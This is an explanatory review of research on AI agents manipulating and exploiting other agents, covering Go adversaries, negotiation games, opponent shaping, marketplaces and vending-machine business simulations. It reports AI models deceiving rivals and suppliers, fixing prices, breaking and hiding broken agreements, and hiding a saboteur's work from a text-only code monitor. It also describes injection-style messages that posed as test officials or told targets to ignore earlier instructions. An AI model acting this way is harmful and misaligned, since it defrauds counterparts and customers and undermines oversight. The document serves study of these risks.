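The adversary in the first row got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. The other four used variations of the ring. Human players find these variations similar and no harder to answer, but training KataGo on one didn't protect it against the next.

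The defenses made exploitation harder. The adversary in the third row, which won 81 percent of its games, won only 4 percent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. *Beyond the Board* reports that a ring adversary's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65 to 27 percent when KataGo examined 16 times as many positions. In the nine-round defense, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

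An adversary's win rate is a lower bound on what an opponent could gain, since a better adversary might win more often. If training fails to produce a successful adversary, the target may still have a weakness that the training missed.

### An opponent that learns only from its profit

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to language models in four economic games. They changed only the opponent's written instructions. The opponent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was also one of the six targets.

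The search for better instructions works as follows.

1. It starts with a small pool of instructions for the opponent.
2. It writes three variations of each set of instructions in the pool.
3. An opponent with each variation plays several games against the frozen target. The variation's score is the opponent's average surplus.
4. The four variations with the highest scores become the new pool.
5. After five rounds of this, the search returns the best set of instructions.

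With at most four sets in the pool, a search tries no more than 60 variations. It doesn't need examples of manipulation or a judge to read the conversations, and it can keep any wording that raises profit. The researchers then measured the original and optimized opponents in 20 new games each, so lucky scores during the search don't inflate the reported gain.

In their version of ultimatum bargaining, two agents have up to ten turns to agree on how to divide 100 units. Each has a cost of 30, so its surplus from a deal is its share minus 30. Without a deal, both get zero. The last column of the table gives the results of a defense described below.

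| Target | Opponent's surplus before search | Opponent's surplus after search | Gain | Target's surplus after search | Target's surplus with defensive rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | 44.50 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | 43.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | 36.35 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | 33.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
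| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | 21.15 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | 18.85 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

The original opponent did only slightly better than an even split, which gives each side a surplus of 20. The optimized opponent's surplus of 65 means it took 95 units and left GPT-OSS-120B with 5. GPT-OSS-120B therefore lost 25 after its cost of 30, when it could have refused the deal and lost nothing. The two surpluses in any deal add up to 40, so an opponent that gets more than 40 must have persuaded the target to accept a loss.

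GPT-5.2 did not avoid this, although the average of 39.10 in its games makes it look as though it narrowly did. The two sides' averages add up to 26 instead of 40, which implies that they made a deal in about 13 of the 20 games. In those deals, the opponent would have averaged about 60 and GPT-5.2 about −20. GPT-5.2 seems to have resisted more often than the other models, but its deals were nearly as bad as those of the weakest models.

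The paper's confidence intervals for the gains are mislabeled. For GPT-5.2, the paper reports a gain of 18.85 but an interval of 25.28 to 52.92, which doesn't include that gain. The interval is centered on 39.10, the opponent's surplus after the search. The intervals for the other targets and games have the same problem. An interval centered on GPT-5.2's gain would run from about 5 to 33, and would be somewhat wider if it allowed for variation in the original opponent's results. So the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

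The opponent also gained against every target in the other three games. In one, a sale, it played a buyer who valued the item at 80, and the seller's cost was 40. Its average surplus against GPT-OSS-120B rose from 29.10 to 60.26, so the average price in completed deals was at most 19.74, less than half the seller's cost. Against GPT-5.2, its average surplus rose from 17.85 to 36.75.

The third game was a public project that cost 100 and was worth 70 to each player. GPT-OSS-120B ended up paying the full cost and losing 30, while the opponent paid nothing and gained 70. In a first-price auction where both bidders valued the item at 30, the opponent's surplus against Kimi-K2 rose from 4.45 to 27.35. The bidders could exchange messages before bidding, and the opponent won almost every auction for very little by persuading Kimi-K2 to bid close to zero.

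### The tactics that survived the search

Some of the successful tactics are familiar from human bargaining, such as opening with an extreme figure, claiming that another offer was about to expire, or repeatedly asking for the lowest price the seller would take. Others are better suited to a language model, such as posing as an official running the test, announcing that the rules required a low bid, or warning that further haggling would count against the target. In one ultimatum bargaining message, the opponent claimed that the display had reversed the two shares, so the target would get 95 units by accepting 5.

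Wang, Politi and colleagues' own examples cast doubt on their claim that the opponent did not mainly rely on prompt injection (instructions planted in a message). Several groups of messages tell the target to ignore its earlier instructions, and three groups have "prompt injection" in their names. A language model chose the names after the search, so they are only a rough guide to why the messages worked. The researchers don't report how often each tactic appeared or how much it earned.

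It is also unclear whether each opponent learned anything specific to its target. The researchers ran a separate search for each target but report no games in which an optimized opponent faced a target it hadn't practiced against. A fake notice from the organizers might work on all six models. If so, the search found an opponent that is better at manipulating models in general, rather than one that exploits the quirks of GPT-OSS-120B or Kimi-K2. Playing each opponent against the other targets would settle this, as the tests against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo did for the Go adversary.

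### Turning failures into rules

Wang, Politi and colleagues also used the same games to build a defense. They collected games in which the target had accepted a loss or, for auctions, games in which the opponent had won for 5 or less. They gave the records to the target model, which summarized its mistakes as a short list of rules. They added this list to the target's instructions and had it play the same opponent again.

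As the last column of the table shows, all six targets now made a profit on average in ultimatum bargaining. GPT-OSS-120B went from losing 25 to gaining 7. In the auctions, the opponent no longer won any item for 5 or less. The repair takes few resources and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

But an even split would have given each target 20, and the best of them averaged 9.30. The averages alone don't show whether the targets still accepted poor deals or many of the negotiations now failed. The stated precision is also doubtful, because the interval around Qwen3-32B's improvement has zero width even though the model's results before the repair varied.

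This test used the same opponent that had produced the failures, so success in it may prove little about new opponents. In the Go experiments, KataGo resisted known adversaries well but still lost to new ones. Wang, Politi and colleagues mention preliminary evidence, without figures, that most of the repaired targets also did well against newly optimized opponents, though a minority of cases needed further rounds of repair. A rule such as "refuse any deal that pays less than your cost" doesn't depend on what the opponent says, so it should hold up better than one that describes a particular fake notice.

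### A small model trained to deceive a larger one

Training can also change the opponent's model itself. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to earn as much as possible against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 17 times as many parameters.

In the game, two players divide 10 coins each round. Each player is privately assigned rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends a message and then states how many coins they want. If they ask for more than 10 in total, they get coins in proportion to their requests. The best arrangement for both is to be honest and give every coin to whoever has the winning hand, which earns each player about 50 points a round on average. If both always ask for everything, they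 average 27.5.

After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, and its earnings rose as GPT-OSS-120B's fell. Sometimes it lied about the rules. For example, when it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to use little reasoning, accepted such claims. In a single run, a model trained against GPT-5 nano exploited it in a similar way.

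The small model can't have won through greater general ability, but part of its strategy would work against many opponents. Asking for every coin works against any opponent that cooperates unconditionally. The lie about scissors exploits a more specific weakness, which is failing to check a claim against rules the opponent already knows.

Piche and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping. During training, an agent that has been doing well becomes more likely to make moves that help its counterpart, and one that has been doing badly becomes more likely to make moves that hurt it. The resulting agents punished greed and returned to cooperation when the counterpart did. A new model trained against one of these agents learned to cooperate because it couldn't earn more by cheating. Two of the eight training runs, however, produced greedy agents.

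*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model, trained for profit, that obtained more than twice the surplus of GPT-5.4 in test negotiations. It kept its advantage against stronger counterparts that it hadn't met in training, which suggests that it relies on general bargaining skill rather than on an opponent's weaknesses.

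### How much practice exploitation takes

A successful adversary proves that a weakness exists, but an agent might not find it unprompted in one conversation. Training the ring adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single V100 graphics processor. The profit-driven search needed far less computation, but it could restart the negotiation with a target that remembered nothing of earlier attempts, whereas a real seller might end the negotiation after the first absurd offer.

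However, an attacker doesn't have to practice on the eventual victim. A company could buy access to the model behind a competitor's agent, practice against it in private, and then start the first real negotiation with the instructions that worked best. The competitor's private instructions to its own agent might make this fail, but none of these experiments tests how much protection such instructions give.

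An opponent can also cause some losses without any practice against the target. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues used 2,500 Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 strange negotiating strategies. A GPT-5 buyer then used them on a seller that valued each of its ten coffee beans at $4. In one strategy, the buyer claims that a mathematical limit in its payment system prevents it from offering more than $3.

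As the seller, Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2 percent of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5 percent and the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 17.1 percent. When GPT-5 negotiated with itself 1,000 times without these strategies, neither side took a loss. The capable models were therefore hard to fool with a strategy that hadn't been chosen for them.

Those low averages may understate how much a buyer could exploit GPT-5. A rate of 0.5 percent could mean that every strategy works once in 200 attempts or that one strategy in 200 works every time. In the second case, a buyer that kept records could discard the failures and exploit GPT-5 reliably. The profit-driven search adds this step of selecting the strategies that work.

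Preparation can also let an agent adapt during a single game. In *Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) built an agent for MicroRTS, a simple war game. They described strategies by six features, such as how many workers gather resources and whether to attack or defend. They then had many strategies play one another and trained a small network to predict the winner of any pairing.

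In a method from Xu and colleagues, a language model reads a summary of the opponent's moves during a real game and identifies the opponent's strategy. The agent then searches for the strategy most likely to beat it, and repeats the process at regular intervals. They report an 85 percent improvement over baseline methods, and the agent also performed well against strategies it hadn't encountered. This comes closer to learning a habit and exploiting it during play, but the agent starts with a list of the features that matter and a network trained on earlier games. A negotiating agent would need a similar list and training for concessions, deadlines and arguments.

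### Shaping a model that is still learning

All these targets were frozen, so the opponent could exploit only habits they already had. Opponent shaping can create new habits. Its original equations require too much computation to be practical for language models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) introduced a simpler method, ShapeLLM, and tested it on two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google.

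The two copies play five episodes of 20 rounds each. After every episode, the ordinary learner adjusts its parameters to earn more in the next one. The shaper adjusts its parameters only after all five episodes, based on its total earnings. It also sees a running count of the outcomes so far, while the learner sees only the last round. The shaper's training can reward a generous move in the first episode that makes the learner easier to exploit in the fourth, and it doesn't need a formula for how the learner learns.

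The table shows average points per round after training, first for two ordinary learners and then for a shaper and an ordinary learner.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
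| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

This prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the earlier examples, except that a lone defector gets 4 points instead of 5. The shaper's 3.96 is nearly the maximum, so the learner was cooperating almost every time while the shaper defected. This is worse for the learner than the extortion Press and Dyson describe, where the victim earns more by giving in than by refusing. Here the learner could have earned ten times as much by always defecting.

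The training history suggests how this happened. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly. By then the learner was probably defecting too rarely to learn that defecting would bring a higher reward.

In matching pennies, one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if their choices differ. Choosing at random guarantees an average of zero. The shaper won almost every round, so its training must have led the learner into a pattern that the shaper could predict. In Chicken, two ordinary learners average 2 points across training runs because one ends up swerving for 1 point and the other drives straight for 3. The shaper consistently got to drive straight.

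In the cooperative games, the same influence helped both sides. In the stag hunt, both players get 4 points for hunting a stag together, but a player who tries it alone gets nothing, so hunting hares is safer. Ordinary learners settled on hares in 90 percent of runs, while a shaper got its partner to hunt stag in every run. In the last game, when the researchers gave the shaper 6 points instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, it taught the learner to cooperate and nearly tripled the learner's score. Whether shaping harms the other player therefore depends on what the shaper gains from cooperation.

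The shaper's extra information doesn't explain its success. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a count of earlier outcomes within the episode, it did no better in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. It seemed to do better in Chicken, but that advantage reversed when they relabelled the other player's moves. Shapers also succeeded against learners that started with different tendencies to cooperate. But the researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games and opponents, partly because the default settings gave unstable results. An exploiter that couldn't repeat this training might not do as well.

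The experiment used one small model that answered with a single word or letter and couldn't argue. A deployed model would face this danger if its developer later trained it on records of its dealings with other agents, because a trading partner could then influence what it learned.

### Adapting can itself be a weakness

An agent with fixed parameters can also learn within a game by responding to the moves it has seen so far. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that another agent can exploit this ability. They used small neural networks that process sequences, as language models do, but were trained only on the prisoner's dilemma.

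The first step was to train an agent in 100-round games against many simple opponents. Each opponent's strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent was not told which opponent it was facing, so it had to infer the strategy from the moves. It learned to approach the best response to each opponent within a single game.

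Weis and colleagues then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, rewarding the frozen agent just enough to keep it cooperating on unfair terms. This was possible only because the frozen agent still responded to its opponent's behavior. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) had already reported extortion, with strategies close to those of Press and Dyson, against agents that learn by changing their parameters. The frozen agent was vulnerable even though its parameters stayed fixed.

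When two of the extorting agents trained against each other, they became cooperative. Each rewarded the other for cooperating and could adapt to the other's rewards. Further training strengthened the pattern. Learning agents reached the same result without these separate stages when they played half their games against one another and half against the simple opponents.

Agents that trained only against another learner ended up defecting. Agents that were told at the start of each game whom they faced also defected, because they no longer had to work it out from the other player's moves. In both cases, the mutual vulnerability that led to cooperation never developed.

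This seems to conflict with Piche and colleagues' finding that ordinary training made several families of language models greedy. The variety of opponents may explain the difference. Weis and colleagues' agents met strategies of every kind, whereas Piche and colleagues' models practiced against copies of themselves, and adding older copies didn't prevent greed without Advantage Alignment. Nobody has yet shown that varied opponents would make language models cooperate in games with conversation, where an agent can lie about its intentions as well as signal them through its moves.

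## Marketplaces and business simulations

The agents that have successfully exploited others so far usually practiced against a frozen target or trained alongside one that was still learning. In an ordinary market, an agent meets counterparts it hasn't prepared for, and nobody tells it to look for their habits. Researchers have watched agents trade real belongings, shop online, run competing vending machines and hunt for saboteurs in a shared project. Stronger agents often did better, and some agents lied to rivals or broke promises to them, but clear cases of one agent learning another's habits and exploiting them are rare.

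### Opus and Haiku in Project Deal

Before Anthropic's market opened, Claude interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. Their answers went into their agents' instructions. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, in separate Slack channels. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. In one all-Opus market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people exchanged goods based on those deals.

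The four markets produced 782 deals, and 161 items sold at least twice, which let Anthropic compare prices for the same item. The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
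| Deals completed per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a 7-point scale | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The median price was only $12, so a difference of $2.50 matters. But the price estimates may reflect more than haggling. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose whom to deal with, and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

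These results fit the simple explanation that Opus is a better trader. It had an advantage in both roles, unlike several models in the negotiation experiments. In one of Anthropic's examples, an Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers bid the price up to $65. A Haiku agent listed the same ruby at $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Opus's advantage began with its higher asking price. A seller normally sets that price before it knows who will reply, so what it learns about the buyer during the sale can't explain the difference in asking prices.

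One comparison looks more like exploitation, though it doesn't establish it. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that an Opus buyer saved overall, which could mean that Opus sellers had found a weakness in Haiku. But the averages cover different items, and Haiku buyers may have bought more expensive ones. Anthropic's price estimates correct for the item, but they assume that an Opus seller gains the same amount whichever model is buying, so they can't show whether Opus did especially well against Haiku. Even if it did, Opus might have pushed equally hard against every buyer while Haiku gave in sooner.

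The agents had habits that a counterpart could have exploited. In one sale between two Opus agents, the seller asked $75 for a folding bicycle that needed repairs, and the buyer offered $55. The seller suggested splitting the difference, and they agreed on $65. If this seller always split the difference, the buyer would have paid less by starting with a lower bid, but it couldn't have known that from a single exchange. When Haiku represented the same seller, the same buyer's agent got the bicycle for $38.

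Anthropic could detect exploitation by checking whether an Opus agent bargained harder with a counterpart that had made concessions in an earlier sale. The agents traded in a shared channel, so they could in principle have read one another's past deals.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Sellers who asked for this received about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference fell to about $1. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid $0.56 more than other buyers. Chance could explain both of these differences. The results don't rule out a modest effect, and Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's instructions did affect their agents' performance. But if a model's bargaining habits usually persist despite its owner's instructions, they will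 be more useful to an exploiter.

The participants didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. An owner who doesn't notice that their agent gets poor prices has no reason to replace it or change its instructions, so its weaknesses may last long enough for others to learn them.

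### Shopping agents and product listings

A seller in Project Deal had only a few chances to observe any one buyer. An online store may receive thousands of visits from shopping agents that run on the same model, which makes their habits much easier to learn.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) investigates these habits with a test system called ACES, in which researchers varied what agents saw to measure which features caused them to choose a product. Labeling a product "Overall Pick" made agents much more likely to buy it, while labeling it "Sponsored" made them less likely. Small changes to a product's title could also shift its share of sales considerably. A product's position on the page can also affect whether agents choose it.

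A seller can test changes to learn which ones work. If a new title would raise a product's share of purchases from 12 to 16 percent, the seller would need about 1,200 shopping visits with each title to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. A large store might get that many visits in a day.

Whether this counts as exploitation depends on how the new title affects the buyer. A clearer title may help the agent find what its user wants, so the buyer loses nothing. If the title leads the agent to choose a worse or more expensive product, the seller gains at the buyer's expense. A title that worked equally well on every model would show a general skill at writing for AI shoppers.

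In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft released in 2025, all the models tested had a strong bias toward the first proposal they received. This made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better product. A seller that answers every customer immediately can profit from the bias without studying any of them. A seller that learned which customers compare offers could save its best terms for them.

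A seller's knowledge of shopping agents can quickly go out of date. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that an update to the underlying model could move sales from one product to another even when nothing in the store had changed. Sellers would have to keep testing and revising their listings. The paper proposes public dashboards showing each shopping agent's biases, which would help people choose an agent and help regulators monitor the market. But sellers could also use the dashboards to learn the biases without having to test for them.

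### Vending machines, alone and with rivals

An agent running a business deals with the same suppliers and rivals for months, while a shopping agent picks from a list. *Vending-Bench 2*, made by Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave over long periods, simulates such a business with a vending machine. A model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat the model. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end.

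In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. The agents can email one another, trade goods and make agreements, but each gets its own score. According to Sizov (2026), the agents in the July 2026 games wrote to each other under human names and knew that their rivals were AI models, but not which model was behind which name. To use anything it knew about GPT-5.6 Sol, a model therefore first had to work out from the emails and prices which rival was Sol.

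Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran a vending machine alone, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* presents that figure as its result against competitors. The solo results in the table come from Andon Labs, the July Arena balances from the Japanese news aggregator TechFeed, and the September Arena balances from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

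| Model | Average when alone | Average in the Arena | Arena rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 |

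All five models earned less when they had rivals. Comparing the two settings could help separate skill at running a business from skill at dealing with competitors. For example, Opus 5 earned about $1,600 more than GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran a machine alone, but about $400 less when they competed. GPT-5.6 Sol may have handled its rivals better, but the reversal could easily be due to chance, because the solo averages are uncertain by roughly $2,100 for Opus 5 and $1,300 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol has a clearer lead. It won three of four Arena games and earned the most of the three September models when alone, which suggests general strength.

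### Selling to a rival that needs stock

The agents' emails and private reasoning show more clearly how they tried to gain from one another. When GPT-5.2 ran short of stock in the Arena games, Claude Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22 to 75 percent, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Futurism mentions KitKats and Snickers among the goods Opus sold to desperate rivals.

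Opus was taking advantage of GPT-5.2's circumstances. Any agent with an empty machine has good reason to pay more for stock, whatever its habits. The episode would count as exploitation in the sense used here if Opus had noticed that GPT-5.2 repeatedly ordered too late and had bought extra stock in advance to sell to it.

Later models tried to create this kind of dependence. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to become a rival's wholesaler to dictate the rival's prices. In its reasoning, Fable described "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being told to. According to TechFeed, it offered rivals bulk discounts if they let it influence their retail prices.

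These plans require some understanding of what a rival needs, but not of how it tends to behave. They also differ from opponent shaping, which influences what a rival learns, because a wholesaler that threatens to cut off supplies changes which options are viable for its customer.

### Price agreements and broken promises

The Arena's agents also agreed to keep prices high. In the Opus 4.6 games, four models joined such an agreement, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. A price agreement mainly takes money from customers, and the agents in it may all gain. Making one therefore doesn't exploit the other members, but breaking one can.

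The best-documented betrayal comes from the July 2026 games, in which all three agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that all three would sell out at a profit within days. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Sizov adds that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

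A simplified example shows why a one-cent cut was so profitable. Suppose 90 customers each want a drink and always choose the cheapest machine, or divide equally if the prices are the same. At $2.15, each of the three agents sells 30 bottles and makes a profit of $19.50. If one agent charges $2.14 and the others keep their promise, it sells all 90 bottles and makes a profit of $57.60.

Sol needed the others to agree to the price floor, but after that it didn't need to know much about them. Even if one of them had also secretly planned to charge $2.14, Sol would still have earned more that day by charging $2.14 than by charging $2.15 and selling nothing. The betrayal resembles defecting in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, except that the Arena continues the next day and the victim can respond.

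Opus responded by emailing Sol to accuse it of manipulation, but said it wouldn't report Sol to the company's management, since Sol's actions were competitive and not fraudulent. It then lowered its price to $2.14. Sol complained to management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus. Management answered every complaint with the same noncommittal message and never intervened.

Sol now had evidence that Opus would complain privately and match a lower price, but wouldn't report its rival. An agent that wanted to exploit this could keep breaking agreements with Opus and behave better toward a rival that did report it. There is little sign that Sol did this, because it broke only two agreements in all the games.

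Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and Kimi K3 broke one. These counts don't measure how often each model breaks the agreements it makes, because a model that makes more agreements has more to break. Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six of its Arena games. If it made 50 agreements, for example, it would have broken 22% of them, a lower rate than the 50% of a model that made two and broke one.

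In one case, Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, while Kimi faced low prices from both rivals. Concealing a broken promise is ordinary deception, which can hurt any counterpart that doesn't check. To establish that Opus was exploiting Kimi's habits, the records would need to show that it had noticed Kimi checking prices less often than Sol did and deceived Kimi for that reason.

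### Which models join a cartel?

Fable 5's five Arena games against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed dispositions that another agent could have learned. Fable started every price-fixing agreement, Opus accepted invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never did. An agent that noticed this could stop inviting GPT-5.5 and concentrate on Opus. Researchers could check for such learning by counting Fable's invitations to each rival over the year. If Fable was learning, its invitations to GPT-5.5 should have become rarer after each refusal.

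Fable sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but finished behind both competitors.

Fable's behavior would also have been hard to predict from its stated principles. In its private reasoning during one run, Fable ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, even in a simulation. It later considered offering a rival a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization." Another agent that could read the first statement would have wrongly concluded that Fable would not consider such an agreement. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 similarly recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later proposed price floors and a division of products.

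In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in ten. The evidence of a difference is stronger for the next two versions of Opus. Opus 5 took part in price-fixing in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered it about 30 times across its solo and Arena runs and rejected it every time.

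Andon Labs published its results for Opus 5.5 in September 2026, about two months after its results for Opus 5. A rival that had learned to count on Opus 5's cooperation would soon have been wrong about Opus 5.5. Changes can also go in the other direction. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes less misconduct than in earlier Claude models, but the newer Fable 5 went back to negotiating deceptively and seeking power over rivals.

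### Lies to rivals and suppliers

Some of the most striking episodes involve lies that could work on almost anyone. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 deliberately sent its competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so several simulated months later. Rivals that trusted the advice lost money, but Opus didn't need to know which of them were especially trusting.

Models also lied to suppliers in solo games. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the text available to the model or the model's reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose. This rule excludes ordinary memory errors, which are common.

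In one solo game, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and asked its supplier for a price of $1.00, but the supplier refused. Opus then told another supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. In another game, it multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and claimed that a previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. It also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks.

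Any buyer can bluff any supplier with a false quote, but over a year-long game an agent could learn which suppliers match quotes without asking for proof. If it recorded this, lied to those suppliers and bargained honestly with the rest, it would be exploiting their habit. The simulation's note-taking tools would make this easy, and the notes would help show whether an agent had done it deliberately.

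### Mistaken beliefs in the AI Village

An agent can also act on a mistaken belief about its counterpart's habits or motives. This happened in the AI Village, a public project in which agents from several companies work together. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game in which 12 agents watched each other for sabotage while they built a role-playing game. Each agent had its own computer, persistent memory and access to a group chat.

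Every morning, each agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a 1 became a saboteur for the day. A saboteur tried to put a recognizable reference to an egg into the game without the others noticing. The agents could hold up to four meetings a day and vote to remove a suspect until the next day.

GPT-5 had technical problems on the first day and said little, which made the other agents suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 examined the blank spaces in a script GPT-5 had written and decided that they spelled "EGG." All the other agents joined DeepSeek in voting out GPT-5, which apologized although it had never been a saboteur.

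The agents made two mistakes about the evidence. First, they let GPT-5's silence on day one influence what they believed on day two. Each agent rolled again for its role every morning, so even a correct suspicion about GPT-5's role on day one would not have helped them guess its role on day two.

The second mistake was to search hard for a pattern and then treat finding one as strong evidence. Suppose an innocent script has a 3 percent chance of seeming to contain "EGG" under any particular way of reading its spaces. An agent that tries 100 independent ways has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one match. The unanimous vote added little, because the other agents were following DeepSeek's accusation and hadn't found evidence of their own.

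The agents also had trouble distinguishing sabotage from incompetence. DeepSeek hallucinated a die roll, and Gemini 2.5 made mistakes when reviewing code. More capable agents sometimes mistook these errors for sabotage.

Watching other agents could change an agent's behavior as well as its beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to act as a saboteur, partly because the other agents might remove it from the project, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the next day. Both models later accepted the role without hesitation.

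The winning saboteur, Claude Opus 4.6, came closest to exploiting a learned habit. The other agents wrote programs that scanned new code for a list of words connected with eggs, and they added to the list whenever they caught a saboteur using a new word. Because the programs checked only text, Claude hid an egg in a visual shape. It succeeded on its second attempt, after learning from its own failure and those of other saboteurs.

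This has most of the features of exploitation, since the group had a regular way of checking code, and Opus learned about it from experience, changed its method and won at the group's expense. But the weakness was in shared scanning programs and wasn't necessarily a tendency of any one model. There was also no second group with different checks, so it's unclear whether Opus would have chosen a different method for that group.

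In Tekofsky's game, Sonnet 4.5 was the only other agent to hide an egg successfully, and the group caught Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. These results don't show which models are better at deception, because dice rolls gave some agents more chances to be the saboteur than others, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 never had that role.

### Few games and simulated stakes

Andon Labs usually bases its Arena comparisons on four to six games. Each game contains thousands of messages, but they aren't independent evidence, because one early betrayal can affect prices for a whole year. Andon Labs warns against reading too much into a single test. The most interesting messages, selected by researchers, can show that a behavior occurred, but not how often it occurred or how much money it earned.

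The simulation also rewards ruthless behavior more than many real businesses would. Agents in Vending-Bench 2 are told that they will be judged solely on their bank balance at the end of the year. In the July Arena games, an agent that broke its word faced retaliation from rivals but no punishment from management. A real company that fixed prices or lied to suppliers could be sued or lose its reputation.

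Some models also reasoned explicitly that nobody would be hurt. Fable 5 considered not paying a customer refund because customers were "part of the simulation anyway." It might behave differently if it believed the customers were real. TechFeed contrasts the Arena results with Anthropic's own tests, in which Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among the company's recent models. Both findings can be true because the tests put the model in different situations. But Petersson of Andon Labs argues that nobody has shown that models can distinguish a benchmark from the real world the way people distinguish video games from real life.

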